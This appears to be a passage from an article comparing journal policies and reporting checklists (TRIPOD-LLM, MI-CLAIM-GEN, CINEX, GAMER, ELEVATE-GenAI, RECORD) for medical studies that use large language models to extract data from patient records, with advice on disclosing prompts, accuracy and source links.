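Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which have had a separate section on AI since January 2026. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose, and humans are responsible for the accuracy of anything AI helped generate. These principles mainly cover writing, editing and reviewing papers. A sentence such as "We used GPT-5.4 to extract dates of diagnosis" would seem to satisfy the disclosure rule without giving the prompt or the error rate. According to Editage, a company that sells services to authors, an earlier ICMJE text said that authors should describe AI used to collect or analyze data in the methods section.

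ICMJE (2026) also added a section on access to data. All authors should be able to review the data behind the results, and when academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data. If a study uses a purchased dataset, it is unclear whether "primary data" means the company's table or the patients' charts. The rule on collaborations also doesn't apply to studies written entirely by company employees, such as Ward and colleagues' test of a prostate cancer dataset made by their employer.

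JAMA's policy, updated in August 2026, allows AI in research methods if authors fully describe its use in the methods section, including the software's name and version, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). Springer, part of the group that publishes *Nature Medicine*, also wants LLM use described in the methods section, according to *Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, though that wording is older and may have changed.

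The most specific rule comes from a much smaller journal, the *Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head and Neck Surgery*. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* calls for the full prompt, the time and date of the query, and the tool and its version for analytical work done with AI. MDedge reports that the World Association of Medical Editors also recommends providing all prompts used for analytical work. Both rules suit someone who typed a few questions into a chatbot. An extraction pipeline may send 100,000 prompts, each containing a patient's notes, so authors could publish only the prompt template and the dates of the run.

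### Checklists for studies about LLMs

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items and 50 subitems for studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate an LLM. Under it, authors should report the model's name, version and last date of training, as well as the date they ran it if they evaluated a closed model. They should also explain how they designed and chose their prompts, but no item explicitly requires them to report the final wording.

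The TRIPOD-LLM items on annotation suit chart abstraction well. They cover the written guidelines, the annotators' experience, the share of records that more than one person labeled, and how often those people agreed. The VERGE study used labels from a single clinician, so it would have to report the share of records with multiple annotators as zero.

The MI-CLAIM-GEN checklist, which Miao, Chen and colleagues (2024) present in *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research*, is stricter about prompts. Under this checklist, researchers should publish every prompt they tested, word for word, with its results, so readers can see whether the reported accuracy comes from the only prompt tried or the best of many. They should also choose their prompt using different patients from those in the final test.

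Several other recommendations in MI-CLAIM-GEN address problems that have come up in extraction studies:

- Authors should name the embedding and retrieval models as well as the main LLM, since the search step can cause errors too.
- They should publish any keywords they used to select patients, such as the single word "lymphedema" in the study of that condition.
- If no earlier method exists, they should compare the model with a trivial rule, such as one that answers "no stroke" for everybody.
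- They should describe how de-identification changed the data, including any shifting of dates.

### A guideline for clinical extraction

Reichenpfader, Zaghir and colleagues published *The consensus-based CINEX guideline for reporting clinical information extraction studies* in August 2026. Unlike the two checklists above, it was designed around the extraction of defined variables. Its 29 items apply to any extraction method, from hand-written rules to LLMs. By the researchers' own comparison, TRIPOD-LLM fully covers 15 of the items, partly covers nine and leaves out five.

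One of the five is how the system handles uncertainty, negation and time. For the invented patient, authors would have to explain how the pipeline treats "suspicious for metastasis". They would also have to define the date of metastatic diagnosis, because CINEX calls for a definition and examples of each type of information extracted. A reader who had the explanation and the definition could predict that the pipeline might return 3 March.

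CINEX also has the most demanding requirements for reporting accuracy. Authors should report performance for each type of information, describe the results of their error analysis and give the formula behind each metric, so a team that counts any date within 90 days as correct would have to disclose that. Authors should provide the exact prompts and explain how they developed them. If they did not test the system at another institution, they should acknowledge this as a limitation. They can mark an item "not applicable" only if they give a reason.

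CINEX has no item on source links. A team whose pipeline returns a quotation with every value could complete all 29 items without reporting how many of the quotations appear in the source or support their values. Reichenpfader and colleagues recognize that a system may extract facts that the source text does not support. They expect the items on data, annotation and error analysis to help expose such errors indirectly, and suggest a later version may need a section on safety.

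The guideline may also reflect who voted on it and where its items came from. Nine of the 20 experts in the first voting round worked in Switzerland, some voters were also authors of the paper, and only 12 experts remained by the third round. The initial list of items came from a review of studies on radiology reports, where a single document often contains the whole answer. That could help explain why no item specifically covers how a pipeline merges conflicting values from many notes, although the guideline recommends describing each step of a complex pipeline.

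### When the LLM is only a tool

Suppose the invented study compares how long patients survive on two drugs after metastatic diagnosis. The paper is about the drugs, and its methods section may describe the LLM in only two sentences. Following TRIPOD-LLM would mean identifying the paper in its title as a study that develops, fine-tunes or evaluates an LLM, which would be misleading. An editor could reasonably decide that neither TRIPOD-LLM nor CINEX applies, even though a wrong date extracted by the LLM changes a patient's calculated survival time just as it would in a paper about the LLM.

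Qualitative researchers have the same problem. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*, a plan for a new checklist in that field, points out that existing AI guidelines focus on developing or evaluating LLMs and on trials of AI.

The drug study would more naturally follow the RECORD statement, a 2015 checklist for observational studies that use routinely collected health data. Under RECORD, authors should list all the codes and algorithms that define exposures, outcomes and confounders, or explain why they cannot. They should also report any validation of the algorithms that selected the patients, and discuss how misclassification could affect the results. An LLM's prompt, document filter and merging rule are all parts of such an algorithm. But RECORD predates LLMs, so authors could believe that writing "extracted by a large language model" is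 enough to comply.

Two newer guidelines cover LLMs used as tools. *Reporting guideline for the use of Generative Artificial intelligence tools* (Luo, Tham and colleagues, 2025) presents GAMER, a checklist for medical research in general, developed with 51 experts from 26 countries. Its nine items include the tool's specifications, the prompting techniques, the tool's role in the study, how researchers verified its content, and its effect on the conclusions. None of the nine specifically addresses a reference standard or accuracy for each variable.

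*ELEVATE-GenAI* (Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed guideline from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. It covers studies where an LLM plays a substantive role, and lists turning health records into data as an example. Authors should report the model version, access date, prompt wording and settings, and compare the output with human work or another benchmark. A separate part covers whether the output includes everything it should, and a team could report missed values there. Another covers checking facts against their sources, with "automated source attribution" as one suggested method. Fleurence and colleagues tried the guideline on a literature review and an economic model, but not on a study that extracted data from patient records.

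A team can also publish the pipeline's validation as a separate paper, following CINEX, and cite it in the drug study. The citation is useful only if the drug study uses the same model, prompts and type of records.

| Text | Model version | Prompt | Reference standard | Accuracy per variable | Human review | Link for each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECORD | No | Only as part of an "algorithm" | Validation of patient selection | No | No | No |
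| TRIPOD-LLM | Yes | How authors designed and chose it | Yes | Not explicitly | Level of human oversight | No |
| MI-CLAIM-GEN | Yes | Every prompt tested | Yes | Not explicitly | Details of any human evaluation | No |
| ELEVATE-GenAI | Yes | Wording | Human work or another benchmark | Metrics suited to the task | Expert review as one option | Suggested as one way to check facts |
| GAMER | Tool specifications | Prompting techniques | No | No | Verification of content | No |
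| CINEX | Yes | Exact wording | Yes, in detail | Yes | Only in error analysis | No |
| Chen and colleagues' advice | Yes | Version | Agreement between annotators | By type of task | Review time and corrections | Yes |

The advice in the bottom row comes from the review by Chen and colleagues, whose framework requires source passages. They also recommend measuring whether each value agrees with its source text, and storing reviewers' corrections with the original evidence spans. This is one research group's advice, not a consensus standard.

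Nothing prevents the authors of a drug study from reporting all of this voluntarily, and it takes little space. For the invented study, the methods section could read:

> We defined the date of metastatic diagnosis as the date of tissue confirmation. A language model (exact version and prompt in the supplement) extracted it from typed notes between 9 and 12 September 2026. The model did not read scanned documents, which 140 of the 2,000 patients had. A reviewer opened the source link for every date and changed 96 dates. Two abstractors who had not seen these dates read 200 randomly chosen charts in full, including scans. The final date matched theirs exactly in 184 charts.

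A reader of that paragraph would know that up to 140 patients could have a problem similar to the one with the invented patient's January letter, and that about 8% of the final dates were wrong after a person had checked every link. The reader would not know about the letter itself.

### How well published studies comply

Nobody appears to have scored published extraction studies against CINEX, which is four months old. Reichenpfader and colleagues list this as a limitation because, without such scoring, it is unclear whether the checklist can separate well-reported studies from poorly reported ones.

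The most direct evidence of inconsistent reporting comes from a review of extraction from radiology reports. *Improving the Reporting Quality of Studies on Information Extraction From Clinical Texts*, by the same team, reports that the reviewed studies varied widely in how they defined the target information, created their reference standards, measured performance and disclosed technical details. A systematic review found poor reporting in the field in 2021, before most extraction pipelines used LLMs.

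Reviews of medical LLM studies in general have reached similar conclusions. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies, used TRIPOD-LLM to assess their reporting. Most described their background and aims adequately, but they often omitted details of the model and prompts and seldom shared code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) found similar weaknesses in radiology. Many of the reviewed studies probably began before TRIPOD-LLM appeared in January 2025, so the findings are better evidence of how researchers report without a checklist than of whether one helps.

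Some reporting gaps are outside a team's control. The Stanford lung disease team could not give the exact model version because the hospital's gateway did not report it. Other gaps come from how the study was done. The clinicians who labeled the Rett syndrome records had no written guideline, so that team had none to publish. A checklist is most useful if the team reads it before starting work.

A completed checklist can also document what a study left out. *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies*, a form filled in for a study of AI diagnosis, records that the code was shared but the patient cases were not, because they were under copyright. It also marks the model card "Not included". This is a proper use of the form, so editors have to read the answers.

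### What authors can share when notes are confidential

MI-CLAIM-GEN has four levels of sharing because teams often cannot publish patient records. Tier 1 means sharing all code and data, tier 2A code with synthetic data, tier 2B code alone, and tier 3 neither code nor data. Most studies of clinical notes could reach tier 2A. Miao and colleagues also suggest publishing the structure of the data, such as field names and formats, so that another hospital can prepare its own records for the same code.

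Prompts are easy to share because the template contains no patient information, except possibly in worked examples, which many teams include and may take from real notes. The team should replace any real examples with invented ones before publication and, ideally, run the test again, since changing the examples can change the results.

Synthetic notes let outsiders check that the code runs and see how it handles difficult wording. An author could publish an invented chart containing a suspicious scan, a later biopsy and a scanned letter, along with the pipeline's output. Readers could then see whether the pipeline simply picks the earliest date. The example would not show how accurate the pipeline is on real charts, which are longer and messier.

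Error tables are probably the most useful thing to publish. For each variable, authors can report the number of correct, wrong, missed and invented values, and describe typical mistakes. Readers can use these counts to judge how much errors might have changed the result. Very small counts can identify someone, so a hospital may require authors to combine rare categories.

A model trained further on patient notes needs more caution because it may have memorized some of the text. Miao and colleagues recommend treating its weights, the numbers learned during training, as carefully as clinical data.

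Authors can publish the source links in a form that only the hospital can trace back to the text. For each value, the file would contain a code for the value, a code for the note and the character positions of the evidence span, but no text. A hash of the whole note would let hospital staff confirm later that the note had not changed. Authors should not publish an ordinary hash of a short span such as "Collected: 14 Mar 2024", because anyone could compute the hash for every date in the year and find the match.

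An outsider could still use these links with the hospital's help. A journal could pick 50 values at random and ask a hospital employee who did not work on the study to check them against the patients' full charts and report only the number of errors. None of the policies or checklists above requires this. The check would take about 25 hours at half an hour per chart, and finding no errors would not rule out an error rate of up to about 6%.
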